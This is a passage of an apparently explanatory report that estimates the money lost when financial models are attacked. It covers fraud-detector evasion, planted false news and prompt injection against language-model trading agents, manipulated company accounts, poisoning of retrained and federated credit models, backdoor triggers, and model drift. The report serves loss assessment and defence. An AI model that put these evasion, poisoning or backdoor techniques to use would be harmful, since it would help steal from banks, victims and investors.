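| BankSealer | 11.5% | 95% | €2.14 million | 75% | €11.67 million |

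Against the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the evasion rate is practically the same for both plans, yet the larger frauds bring in twelve times as much, although the attempted amounts differ only sixfold. The evasion rate is also a poor basis for calculating the amount stolen. The gang sent 58.5% of its planned €2,500 transfers, and if 63% of those had got through, it would have stolen €1.47 million, more than twice the reported sum. The researchers average the evasion rate over victims, so a victim with two attempted frauds counts as much as one with 20, which may explain the gap. Adding up the individual transfers avoids this problem.

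Only part of the stolen money is a loss from evasion. BankSealer caught just 11.5% of the synthetic frauds before any evasion, because the researchers kept the bank's own settings, which mainly flagged transfers from abroad. Fraudsters with no special skill would have stolen much of the €11.67 million anyway. For the random forest, which missed only about 4% of frauds before evasion, nearly all of the €8.08 million is due to evasion. To estimate the loss caused by the attack, an assessor has to subtract what ordinary fraud of the same amounts would have taken.

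Attackers who knew more about the model did not always steal more. An attacker who knew everything about the random forest escaped detection completely, but stole €7.70 million with the larger frauds, slightly less than the attacker who knew nothing, because the informed attacker held back every transfer that the model would have caught. When the attacker knew nothing, the random forest detected at least one fraud against 68% of the victims in the same plan, and Carminati and colleagues think that this risk would deter a real criminal. Biarese (2023), in *AdvBench*, a thesis on attacks against bank fraud detection, similarly found that gradient-based methods steal money but do much worse than methods that need only the model's decisions, unless the attacker knows everything about the system.

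The sums are best read as what a well-equipped gang could take from a bank that didn't react. Banks guard their transaction records, so few criminals could train the substitute detector. All the data came from one bank, and the researchers acknowledge that real defences may be better than the ones they built. They also leave out the cost of false alarms, so the table doesn't show which detector is cheapest overall.

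### Fraudsters who learn and choose their victims

The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* needs no stolen records. It uses reinforcement learning, submitting one fraudulent payment after another, seeing whether the detector accepts each, and adjusting the next to improve its chances. The table shows the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 frauds. With the simulated payments, the attacker can't see or set any input based on the history of the card or the shop. With the real payments, the anonymised ones from 2013, the attacker controls a randomly chosen quarter of the inputs.

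| Data and detector | Ordinary frauds missed | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 18% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | 19% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | 9% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | 10% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

On the simulated payments, the two detectors are almost equally good against ordinary fraud, so a firm that compared them only on past frauds would see no reason to prefer either. At $250 a fraud, 4,000 ordinary attempts would cause losses of about $180,000 with the random forest and $190,000 with the neural network. The learning attacker would raise those losses to $280,000 with the random forest and $970,000 with the neural network.

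The experiment doesn't measure money, but its results give a rough idea of whether the attack would be profitable. Against the random forest, 2,880 of the 4,000 payments fail, and each failure uses up a card. The gang profits if a card costs less than about $97. It would also need to make as many attempts as the firm in the monthly example sees from all fraudsters in two months.

Lunghi and colleagues trained the detectors on data that was half fraud. A real firm would have to make such detectors more lenient to limit false alarms, which would help the fraudster. But the attacker in the experiment also learns immediately and reliably whether each payment worked, and a real firm would not give that feedback. The training data lowers the attacker's success rate in the experiment and the feedback raises it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

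Fraudsters can also gain by choosing whom to rob. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) studied more than three million purchases by over 500,000 users of a real online shopping platform. The researchers trained a model to predict which users the fraud detector protects badly, for instance because their spending is irregular. The detector missed between 92% and 98% of the frauds designed to evade it. Targeting badly protected users increased the money stolen by 30% for these frauds and by 166% for frauds inserted at random, so choosing victims helps unskilled fraudsters most. The attacker's practice detector had the same design as the target, so a real attacker would probably do less well. Even so, estimates that assume victims are chosen at random, such as Carminati's, may be too low.

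### Who pays for a missed fraud

A firm's loss depends on the amount stolen and on the rules for who must refund it. US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments to $50, so the card issuer or the merchant bears most of the loss. For online purchases, the card networks' rules usually let the issuer recover the money from the merchant. The issuer usually bears the loss for chip card payments in shops and for online payments where it confirmed the customer's identity.

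These rules affect what a firm is willing to do about evasion. If the firm in the monthly example passes 60% of its extra $100,000 loss to merchants, it bears $40,000. A stricter threshold would cost it about the same, so it has no financial reason to adopt one, although merchants would save $60,000.

Transfers are harder to reverse than card payments. UK rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. In Brazil, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to block whatever is left in the fraudster's account, but in 2025 this returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims. Zeimarani and colleagues describe one case in which criminals passed on the first stolen sums after two to four minutes and moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts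 in under five hours.

The same paper gives the share of Pix payments for which banks accept a fraud claim (0.0056%) and the average claim (R$1,975). Together these imply accepted claims of about R$660 million a month, of which about R$600 million is never recovered. Unreported frauds would add to this. The figures don't show how much of the loss a better model would have prevented. In the simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.82 reduced the money lost by about a quarter. If evasion made such a model useless and the number of frauds stayed the same, losses would therefore rise by about a third.

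### Missed money laundering

Unlike a missed fraud, a missed laundering case usually costs the bank nothing unless an authority later penalises it for weak controls. The total value of the missed transfers is the scheme's turnover, not the bank's loss. To judge the legal exposure, the assessor should record the number of missed transfers, their value and the period they cover, but exclude these figures from the total for direct losses.

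Launderers adapt much as fraudsters do. In the model in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), they watch which accounts get frozen to infer how suspicious an account must look before it is frozen. They then split transfers, change the timing, use different intermediaries or open new accounts, each at some cost. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) tests a narrower attack, in which a launderer with full knowledge of the detector redirects existing transfers to other criminal accounts. The attack neither adds nor removes transfers, so it can hide more of the scheme without changing the bank's direct losses.

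Accounts that receive stolen money are an exception, because missing a laundering alert on one can cause the bank a direct loss. A UK bank that fails to notice a customer's account collecting the proceeds of scams may have to pay half of the victims' refunds. The assessor can add up these losses by amount, as with any other missed fraud.

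## Estimating losses in trading and company valuation

A fraudster who gets a payment past a bank's model takes a definite sum. Losses from a trading model fed false information are harder to see, because money may never leave the fund's account and the fund may still end the year in profit. The loss is the difference between the profit the fund made and the profit it would have made with true information. Nobody can observe what it would have made, so an assessor has to estimate it.

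### Running the same market twice

Traders test a strategy by running it on past prices and news, which they call backtesting. To estimate the loss from an attack, the assessor runs the backtest twice, once with the true inputs and once with the manipulated ones, and subtracts the second profit from the first.

Suppose a $100 million fund should hold 2% of its money in a share that then rises 5%. The $2 million position would earn $100,000. A false headline instead makes the model short $2 million of the share, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The fund loses $100,000 and misses the $100,000 gain, so the attack costs it $200,000.

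For a fund of value $V$, let $w_t$ be the share of its money in a company on day $t$ (negative for a short position) and $r_t$ the company's return that day. Over a short period,

$$\text{loss} = V \sum_t \left(w_t^{\,\text{true}} - w_t^{\,\text{false}}\right) r_t \;+\; \text{extra trading costs}.$$

The attacker can influence the fund's positions but usually not the share's return. If the share had fallen 5%, the same false headline would have made the fund $200,000 better off. One replay is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous an attack is, and an assessor needs to repeat it across many dates and companies.

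### What a replay leaves out

The loss could be higher or lower than $200,000, depending on the fund's holdings and trading rules. If the fund already held the $2 million position, it would have to sell $4 million of shares to go short and buy $4 million to return to its original position. Trading costs of 0.1% would add $8,000 to the loss. A fund whose rules forbid short positions could only sell what it held, and would lose $100,000. A rule that closes any short position after a 2% rise would limit the total loss to $140,000.

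Replays also assume that the attack wouldn't have changed prices. A $4 million order hardly moves the share price of a very large company. In a small one, the fund might get a price 1% worse on each trade, which would cost another $80,000. A public headline also reaches other traders. If they believe it and push the share from $100 to $97 before the fund sells short, and the share still ends at $105, the attack costs about $265,000. That fall isn't in the historical prices, so the replay can't include it.

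The attacker's profit is missing too. An attacker profits from the fund's mistake only by making a trade of their own. Before a false report on the US company Farmland Partners came out, the people behind it had bet that the company's shares would fall, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2025). Their profit depended on how far the price fell, not on how much any particular fund lost.

If a language model's training data runs past the dates in the replay, the model may have learned how prices moved. That would inflate its profit on true inputs, and therefore the apparent loss from an attack.

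### One day of altered headlines

Early experiments attacked models that forecast from prices. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), small changes to a live price feed misled three forecasting models. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) found that misleading inputs could hurt some participants in a simulated market. Other experiments altered text, as in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, where forecasting models made errors when someone reposted an influential tweet with a word or two changed.

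*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) calculated the effect of the error on a fund's profit. The same researchers had attacked a system that used only prices in *The Ephemeral Threat* (2025), and here they added a language model that judged the tone of news headlines. In a replay of the market from February 2024 to April 2025, the program started with $1 million and traded shares in ten large US companies. The replay accounted for commissions and for trades made at slightly worse prices than expected. With FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text, the program returned 19.2% on true headlines, compared with 7.9% without any news.

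In each attacked run, the researchers altered the headlines about one company on one day, working through the companies and days in turn. They used two alterations that a human reader wouldn't notice. The first kept the model from recognising which company a headline was about, and the second made the headline's tone seem more negative. The first cut the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, or $37,000, and the second by 3.2 points. The largest fall, 17.7 points, came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, but applying the first alteration to headlines about Nvidia on 29 February raised the return by 4.6 points.

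The 17.7-point reduction in returns is for the full 14 months, in the most damaging of several thousand trials, although the paper's abstract describes it as annual.

A single day's headlines can hardly have cost the program 17.7 points directly. If it had a tenth of its money in Tesla and went short instead of long, Tesla would have had to rise by almost 90% to cause that loss. Most of the loss must have come later, because the first wrong trade changed how much money was available for other trades, and those changed the next ones. Rizvani and colleagues describe such a cascade, but a harmless disturbance, such as a headline that arrived a day late, could also set one off. All the FinBERT runs are also compared with the same clean run, so if that run was lucky, almost any disturbance would have lowered its return. Repeating the test with random, harmless changes would show how much of the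 3.7 points comes from the attack.

The choice of language model made a large difference. The table gives the results for the alteration that hid the company's name. The average change counts gains and losses alike.

| Language model | Return on true headlines | Average change under attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 3.9 points | −16.0 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 points | −17.7 points |
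| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 points | −2.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 points | −7.0 points |

A fund that replaced FinLLaMA with o3 would give up 2.7 points every 14 months and save about 3.4 points in each attack. On these figures, the switch is worthwhile only if the fund expects an attack in about four out of five 14-month periods. The paper also tests a cheaper defence, a filter that undid every alteration of this kind, although an attacker could vary the method.

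It is not known how often to expect an attack. Of the 27 finance practitioners who answered a survey by Rizvani and colleagues, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. This figure reflects opinions about what could happen and does not count actual incidents. Sixteen respondents said that data vendors prepare their news, and the researchers think tampering inside a vendor is unlikely.

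### Changed decisions and lost money

Newer tests let a language model choose the trades. They usually report the share of decisions that an attack changes. Some also replay the trades to calculate profits, and the two measures often don't match.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fed false news to such an agent every day for 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023. They compared their own method of generating false news with three general-purpose methods.

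| Source of the false news | Decisions changed, out of 60 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.5% |
| LIFE | 9 | 39.9% |
| Pliny | 10 | 52.7% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 13 | 44.2% |
| AutoRedTrader | 16 | 22.3% |

Three of the four attacks greatly increased the agent's returns. The fourth, which changed the most decisions, lowered them by 1.2 points. These results are probably due to luck, since over 60 days one mistaken sale just before a fall can outweigh everything else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that returns are very sensitive to individual trades, but still count the 1.2-point loss as evidence of harm. The same table includes gains of up to 29 points, so a loss of 1.2 points in this experiment is indistinguishable from chance.

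Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a team of language-model agents trading Bitcoin and shares in four large US technology and car companies. They used only the first three months of 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the prices. To measure the effect of each decision, they changed one day's trade and recalculated the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. An attack on the agent that makes the final decision, which requires access that a dishonest employee might have, changed 97% of decisions, but the portfolio lost only $43 per attempt on average. In the typical successful attempt, it lost nothing. The portfolio could not go short, so an order to sell a share it didn't own had no effect. Planted news articles changed 21% of decisions, and the portfolio gained $4 on average.

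Sustained attacks did more damage. The best of four ways of organising the agents beat holding the same assets by 12.3 points on true news, but by only 0.3 points when a tenth of its news articles were false. Another design's lead fell from 5.4 points to 1.4. The design that earned the most therefore had the most to lose, which its success rate alone would not show. Na and colleagues left out trading costs, so they may understate the harm from attacks that make the agents trade more often.

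Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave an agent built on GPT-4o-mini false news about 15 US companies. The news changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while prompt injection changed only 14%, probably because the agent's job is to act on news. Five of the most effective attacks changed 45% of the decisions made by GPT-5, a stronger model.

They then replayed two months of trading in six companies, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money in each account. A single false news item gained the victim an average of $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. A campaign of daily bad news cost the victim $309 on average, while daily good news earned the victim $1,309, more than half of it from one company, Micron. The good-news campaign also deepened the account's worst fall from its peak by an average of 7.9 points. An assessor who looked only at profit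 would call that attack harmless, even though it exposed the account to risk that the owner never chose.

The attacker's gain looks small as well. Posting a false item costs almost nothing, but Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who traded ahead of a deceived account would make about $10. Making $100,000 would take some 10,000 accounts deceived by the same post, plus the capital to trade against them. The estimate is rough and leaves out the larger price moves that might follow if many firms sold at once.

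Real campaigns would also meet resistance that the replay omits. These tests repeated a report of a chief executive's arrest every day for two months, but a real company would deny it within hours. Wang and Saxena found that the agent still acted on one false item buried among as many as 240 ordinary headlines, but they leave for future work a test that includes genuine reports contradicting the item.

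### Two false headlines in real markets

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500, the main index of large US shares, lost an estimated $136 billion in market value, or about 0.9%. Prices recovered within minutes, after the agency and the White House denied the story.

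The $136 billion does not measure anyone's loss. An investor who did nothing had the same wealth ten minutes later. People who sold near the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. If $1 billion of shares changed hands at 0.5% below their proper price on average, sellers lost $5 million in total. A fund that sold $100 million of shares at the lowest point and bought them back after the recovery would have lost about $900,000.

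The false headline of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further. Shares were falling over new US tariffs when posts on X falsely claimed that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC broadcast the claim and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, was briefly up 3.4%. It lost most of the gain within about half an hour, as the White House called the story false. The 8.5% rise from low to high is an upper limit on the headline's effect, because it includes any recovery that had begun beforehand.

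The 2025 headline seems to have come from a misreported interview, and no deliberate attack on a trading model is known to have caused it. It still shows that a replay's estimate of the loss depends on when the replay closes the position. A fund that bought the index at its peak and sold at the end of the day lost 3.5%. Two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and a fund that had kept its shares until that evening was 4% ahead. A replay that traded only at the next morning's prices, as those of Rizvani and colleagues and of Wang and Saxena do, would also have missed the 2013 crash.

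It is unclear how much of either move came from automated trading. The speed suggests that programs took part, but many trading programs respond only to prices and would have followed a sudden move without reading the news, and human traders saw the headlines too. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved in 2013, and there appears to be no public breakdown for 2025. The two events are good evidence that false news can move a whole market for minutes, but they can't be used to estimate losses from deceived language models, which hardly anyone used for trading in 2013.

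### Company accounts that must satisfy two models

Valuation models use company accounts and work more slowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff and colleagues, July 2025), the study of manipulated reports mentioned earlier, assumes that a struggling company has to satisfy two calculations at once.

A company wants high earnings per share, which investors calculate as profit after preferred dividends, divided by the number of shares. It also wants a low M-score, which regulators and analysts calculate as a weighted sum of eight ratios, most of which compare this year's accounts with last year's. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. These aims conflict because the M-score rises when profit exceeds the cash coming in, as it usually does when profit is invented. When the researchers altered accounts only to raise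 earnings, they met both aims in at most 13% of cases.

Their own method has two aims, raising earnings and lowering the M-score, and repeatedly works on whichever is further from being met. They applied it to 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed cases of accounting fraud. No item could change by more than a set percentage, and every change had to carry through to the related totals. With a limit of 5% per item, the attack achieved both aims in 49% of the reports. It succeeded in 66% with a limit of 20%, and in 64% with a limit of 40%. When they added a second fraud model as a third target, the attack still succeeded in 63% of the reports at the highest limit.

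These detailed results are weaker than the paper's headline claim that earnings rose by over 100%, and fraud scores fell by 15%, in about half of cases. Earnings rose that much in some cases, but the average change was between 33% and 58%, depending on the limit. The researchers also calculate percentages in an unusual way, dividing the change by the average size of the old and new figures. A change of 100% therefore means that earnings tripled, and no change can exceed 200%. Any change from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, even if the company goes from losing one cent a share to earning one cent.

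The 15% figure has a similar weakness, because the study counts any fall in the M-score as a success, even if the score stays above the cut-off. A 15% fall takes a company from −1.70 to about −1.98, which clears it of suspicion, but a company that starts at −1.50 ends at about −1.74 and is still suspect.

The study doesn't estimate what investors would lose. Suppose a company has 10 million shares and truly earns $1 a share. If investors pay 15 times earnings, each share is worth $15. If the company reports $1.50 and investors believe it, the price rises to $22.50 and the company's market value grows by $75 million. The $75 million overstates the loss, because most shareholders bought earlier and see the price rise and fall back. If investors buy a million existing shares at the inflated price, they overpay by $7.5 million, which goes to the sellers, who may include the company's managers.

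Exposure of the fraud can cost more than the false price did. If lawsuits and lost trust push the shares down to $12, the buyers lose $10.5 million and the holders of the other nine million shares lose $27 million compared with the honest price. An estimate should separate these two losses, since the second depends on how the fraud affects the business.

All these figures assume that nobody else detects the false accounts. Raff and colleagues point out that the attack does nothing to deceive an auditor, and journalists or investors questioning the managers may also find the fraud. The 49–66% is therefore only the rate at which altered accounts satisfy two formulas. The rate at which a company could publish such accounts and sell shares on the strength of them is probably much lower.

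## Accounting for drift, gradual poisoning and late detection

A failure that costs little each day can become expensive if nobody notices it for months. Suppose fraudsters find a gap in a payment firm's model. The firm loses an extra $1,000 on the first day, $2,000 on the second and so on, as more fraudsters learn of the gap. If the daily loss grows by $g$ each day, the total after $n$ days is

$$g\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

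If the daily loss starts at $1,000 and grows by $1,000 a day, the total loss is $465,000 after 30 days and $4,095,000 after 90 days. Tripling the time to discovery therefore multiplies the total loss by almost nine, while tripling the daily loss and its growth would only triple the total.

Losses can also grow more slowly or faster than this. A broker who brings in the same number of dishonest applicants every month causes damage in proportion to the delay in detection. If thefts double every week for eight weeks, the first four weeks account for only 6% of the total. A few weeks of data are rarely enough to tell which pattern applies, and no pattern lasts forever, because a firm handles a limited number of payments. Calculating the loss for several possible discovery dates is safer than extending one curve.

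Losses also continue after discovery. The firm keeps making bad decisions until it changes the model or its rules, and a lender still holds the loans it has already made. When the collections staff in the earlier example noticed the dishonest broker after six months, the lender had 144 of the broker's loans on its books, and most of the defaults were still to come.

### Why firms find out late

Lenders usually count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue. If a borrower takes out a loan on 1 January and misses the first payment on 1 February, the default appears in the records in early May. Many credit models predict whether a borrower will default within a year, so a lender has to wait a year to check a prediction fully.

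Firms never observe some outcomes. A lender can't know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a bank that blocks a payment often can't confirm fraud unless the customer responds. If a model starts refusing sound borrowers or blocking legitimate payments, the firm's records may therefore contain no sign of the error.

Retraining can then make the error permanent. Suppose 10% of payments at a new kind of shop are fraudulent, and the firm declines payments with a fraud risk above 8%. Its old model was not trained on data from such shops and approves all their payments. Victims report only 60% of the frauds, so the firm's records show a fraud rate of 6%. The next model learns that rate, which is below the 8% threshold, so the firm keeps approving the payments, and each later model learns from records with the same underreporting.

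A lender can break this cycle by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. With a profit of $600 on a repaid loan and a loss of $6,000 on a default, 200 such loans cost the lender $78,000 if 15% of the borrowers default. If only 5% default, the lender earns $54,000 and learns that the model was wrong.

### The population stability index

While they wait for outcomes, many lenders watch for changes in the scores. The usual measure is the **population stability index** (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share when the firm built the model. If $e_i$ is the original share in band $i$ and $a_i$ is the current share,

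$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major shift. If a model used to put half of all applicants in each of two bands and now puts 60% in one and 40% in the other, the PSI is

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + (-0.1)\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.$$

This is well below the alarm level, which the index reaches only at a split of about 66 to 34. But suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants a month and refuses everyone in the shrinking band. It now approves 1,000 more people a month. If 15% of them default, it loses $390,000 a month while the index shows little change.

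The index also doesn't show the direction of a shift. A shift to 40/60 gives the same 0.04 as a shift to 60/40, although one leads to more loans and the other to fewer. The index can also raise an alarm by chance when there are few cases. With ten score bands and 40 applications, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.2, so the usual thresholds don't suit small groups.

### Small groups with large losses

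In the earlier example of a firm with a million payments a month, missing 80 more frauds of $3,100 each cost $248,000. If those 80 payments leave a top score band that held 1% of all payments, the PSI is less than 0.000001. Calculating the index from each band's share of the money instead of its share of the payments would help little, because $248,000 would still be a tiny part of the total. The firm is more likely to notice the change if it tracks confirmed fraud separately for large payments.

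Dividing the data by source helps in a similar way. Suppose the lender with the dishonest broker makes 12,000 loans in six months, of which about 600 would normally default. Chance alone moves that number by about 24 in either direction. The broker's 144 loans produce about 22 defaults, too few to stand out in the total. Among 144 ordinary loans, the lender would expect about seven defaults, give or take three, so comparing brokers makes the problem obvious once the loans have had time to default.

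Such comparisons also produce false alarms. If a lender checks 200 honest brokers every month and flags any whose defaults are more than two standard deviations above normal, about five will be flagged each month by chance. If the lender requires stronger evidence, it will have fewer false alarms but find real cases later. Missed first payments and customers' fraud reports give earlier warning than full defaults, and supervisors expect lenders to monitor outcomes of this kind.

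### Evasion that turns into poisoning

Fraudsters can poison a bank's model without access to its training data, because the bank retrains on unreported frauds as if they were genuine payments. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) measured how much money a gang could steal this way. It simulated two months of attacks on 30 customers, using transfers from an Italian bank, mostly with invented frauds added. The simulated gang had malware on the victims' devices and practised on its own copy of a fraud detector. It began with modest transfers and increased the amounts as the bank retrained its model.

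The table shows the results for the boldest of three strategies, when the gang knew nothing about the bank's detector and the bank retrained it every two weeks. The numbers of frauds are the published shares multiplied by the 475,767 transfers in the dataset.

| Detector | Frauds stored as genuine | Share of all transfers | Money stolen | Victims for whom the bank caught a fraud | Median days to detection |
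|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 55 | 0.011% | €65,107 | 91% | 10.3 |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 64 | 0.014% | €62,549 | 84% | 10.0 |
| Boosted trees | 96 | 0.020% | €264,530 | 71% | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 79 | 0.017% | €238,913 | 70% | 4.0 |
| Neural network | 106 | 0.022% | €273,443 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Support vector machine | 113 | 0.024% | €349,876 | 57% | 4.5 |

The support vector machine, which separates frauds from genuine transfers with a single boundary, had a shorter median detection time than the random forest but allowed more than five times as much theft. This is because the median leaves out frauds that the bank never caught, which have no detection time. A firm that reports its average time to detection has the same problem, and should also estimate how many cases it never finds.

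Across all strategies, a gang with limited knowledge stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average. A gang that knew everything about the detector stole up to €1,029,231 without detection, with corrupted records making up about 0.035% of all transfers. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference in most cases. But when the gang had full knowledge, weekly retraining nearly doubled the thefts from the neural network, possibly because the false records entered the model sooner.

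It isn't clear how much of this money was stolen because of poisoning. Some of the frauds would have passed even if the bank had never retrained. The gang also planned from the start to increase the amounts, by up to 175% a round in the boldest strategy, so larger thefts don't prove that the model had become more lenient. To measure the effect of poisoning, an assessor would run the same attack against a model retrained without the missed frauds and subtract that total from the original one.

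Real losses could be higher than these, because the detectors wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers. Few banks would accept that rate, and a detector that flagged fewer transfers would have missed more frauds. Losses could also be lower, because few gangs have the banking data needed to build a practice detector. In similar simulations by Biarese, the gradient methods that yielded less money evaded detection more often, so the success rate is a poor guide to the loss, and the number of corrupted records is no better.

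Filtering out unusual records didn't help, because the gang had copied its victims' habits. Paladini and colleagues had more success when they altered genuine transfers to look like stealthy frauds and trained the detectors to recognise them. This reduced the amount stolen by 91% for the support vector machine in the table. It also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector, and in one test on the random forest with the anomaly detector, the gang stole 32% more.

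Poisoning can stay hidden for a long time and then do sudden damage. In a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, summarised in the survey by Zeng and colleagues, an attacker added a few false records in each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds and 0.73% after ten, but 30% after fifteen. Extending the first ten rounds in a straight line would have predicted about 1.1%. The data were artificial points on a plane, so the timing wouldn't carry over to a bank, but the result shows that the early effects of a slow attack can be a poor guide to its later damage.

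### Poisoning a shared credit model

When several lenders train one model together, a dishonest member can corrupt it for everyone. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided LendingClub loans equally among 50 simulated lenders. The malicious lenders trained on wrong outcomes but kept their updates close to the previous shared model to avoid detection.

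| Malicious lenders | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 96.3% | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 94.6% | 3.4 points |
| 30% | 80.1% | 22.2 points |
| 40% | 70.9% | 26.6 points |

When 30% or 40% of lenders were malicious, results varied widely because the attack ruined some runs and did little harm in others. Chance probably contributed to this, because only five lenders took part in each round. When 40% are malicious, they outnumber the honest lenders in about 31% of rounds, compared with 0.5% when 10% are malicious.

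These accuracy figures can't be converted into financial losses because they don't separate defaulters who were approved from sound borrowers who were refused. They are also hard to interpret. About a fifth of LendingClub's completed loans default, so a lender that approved everyone would score roughly 80%, the same as the poisoned model at 30%. The 97.5% accuracy without an attack is high enough to suggest the same leakage as in other LendingClub studies. Dong and colleagues propose a defence in which the lenders vote on each update and lose a deposit if they back a harmful one. It kept accuracy above 95% even when 40% of the lenders were malicious.

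An attack is harder to detect when it doesn't change the model's average performance. In *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (2023), a lender and a partner company have different data on the same borrowers, and only the lender knows who defaulted. During training, the lender's system sends the partner corrections for each record. The corrections tend to be larger for defaulters, who are rare, so the partner can guess who they are. The partner then finds a single alteration, called a trigger, that makes the model treat defaulters as safe.

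The partner plants the trigger in its own data in only one of 100 training passes, but it alters all its records in that pass. The trigger worked on about 99% of the targeted LendingClub cases, while AUC stayed near 0.96. An AUC that high again suggests leaked information, so the attack might work less well on a realistic model.

The loss depends on how often the partner uses the trigger. If the partner uses it to get 50 applicants a month approved, each with a 30% risk of default, the lender loses an average of $1,380 per applicant. That adds up to $828,000 over a year, and a monthly AUC report would show no problem.

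*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) compared attacks of this kind under the same conditions. It found them considerably less effective than earlier papers had implied, and none worked consistently well across datasets. Attacks aimed at several outcomes at once tended to produce the most common ones. Credit fraudsters may still have an advantage, because the outcome they want, "will repay", is the common one.

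An attacker who wants to change the outcome of a single case needs very little data. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) planted false training records to change a model's answer on a chosen case. On a credit dataset, one record was enough every time for a random forest. With boosted trees, the attack succeeded in 20% of cases with one record and 97% with five, while with logistic regression it never succeeded in more than 5%. The random forest was among the most resistant detectors in the Italian bank simulation, so neither result identifies a type of model that is safe in general. The financial damage is limited to the chosen cases, so someone who wants 200 bad loans approved would probably need to plant records for each of them.

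### What drift has cost

When conditions worsen, drift causes only part of the rise in losses. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and a recession raises the default rate from 5% to 8%. The 30 extra defaults cost it $198,000, including lost profit. With an up-to-date model, the lender would have refused the 100 riskiest of these borrowers, 15% of whom default, and saved $39,000. Only that $39,000 is due to the outdated model, because the lender would have lost the other $159,000 anyway.

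Real cases rarely allow such a clean division, but they are better evidence than the comparison of loans from calm and stressed markets, which included no recession. The best-known case is Zillow, a US property website that bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To set its offers, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, just as the rapid rise in house prices was slowing. Homes took months to resell, so Zillow greatly increased its purchases before it knew what the earlier ones would sell for.

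In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes it held. The business lost $881 million before tax that year, but this includes staff, renovation and financing costs, some of which Zillow would have paid even with perfect forecasts. The write-down is closer to the cost of overpaying, though it relied on estimates of future sale prices.

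Accounts differ on how far the model was to blame. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, attributed the closure to the unpredictability of house prices. Two weeks earlier, the company had paused new purchases, citing a backlog of renovations. Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that managers had raised the model's prices to buy more homes. If that is right, part of the loss came from a business decision. Opendoor, a larger competitor, made a gross profit on its homes in the same quarter, so a change in the market can't be the whole explanation.

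A year later, in the third quarter of 2022, Opendoor wrote down its homes by $573 million after mortgage rates rose sharply and house prices fell in many of its markets. Any buyer that held thousands of homes would have lost money in that market, so this figure too is an upper limit on the losses its forecasts caused.

During the pandemic, credit models often erred in the opposite direction. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, which in earlier recessions would have meant a wave of defaults, but government payments and loan holidays prevented most of them. JPMorgan Chase set aside $17.5 billion for credit losses in 2020 and then reversed $9.3 billion in 2021. These sums reflect managers' judgement as well as models, and the reversed amount was never a realised loss. Such an error costs a bank the profit it would have made on sound loans it refused in the meantime, which its accounts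 do not record.

The loan holidays also distorted the data. US lenders had to keep reporting many borrowers as up to date while their payments were on hold, so some people looked safer than they were. Models trained on those records risked underestimating defaults once the support ended. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models, but the survey did not estimate the financial cost.

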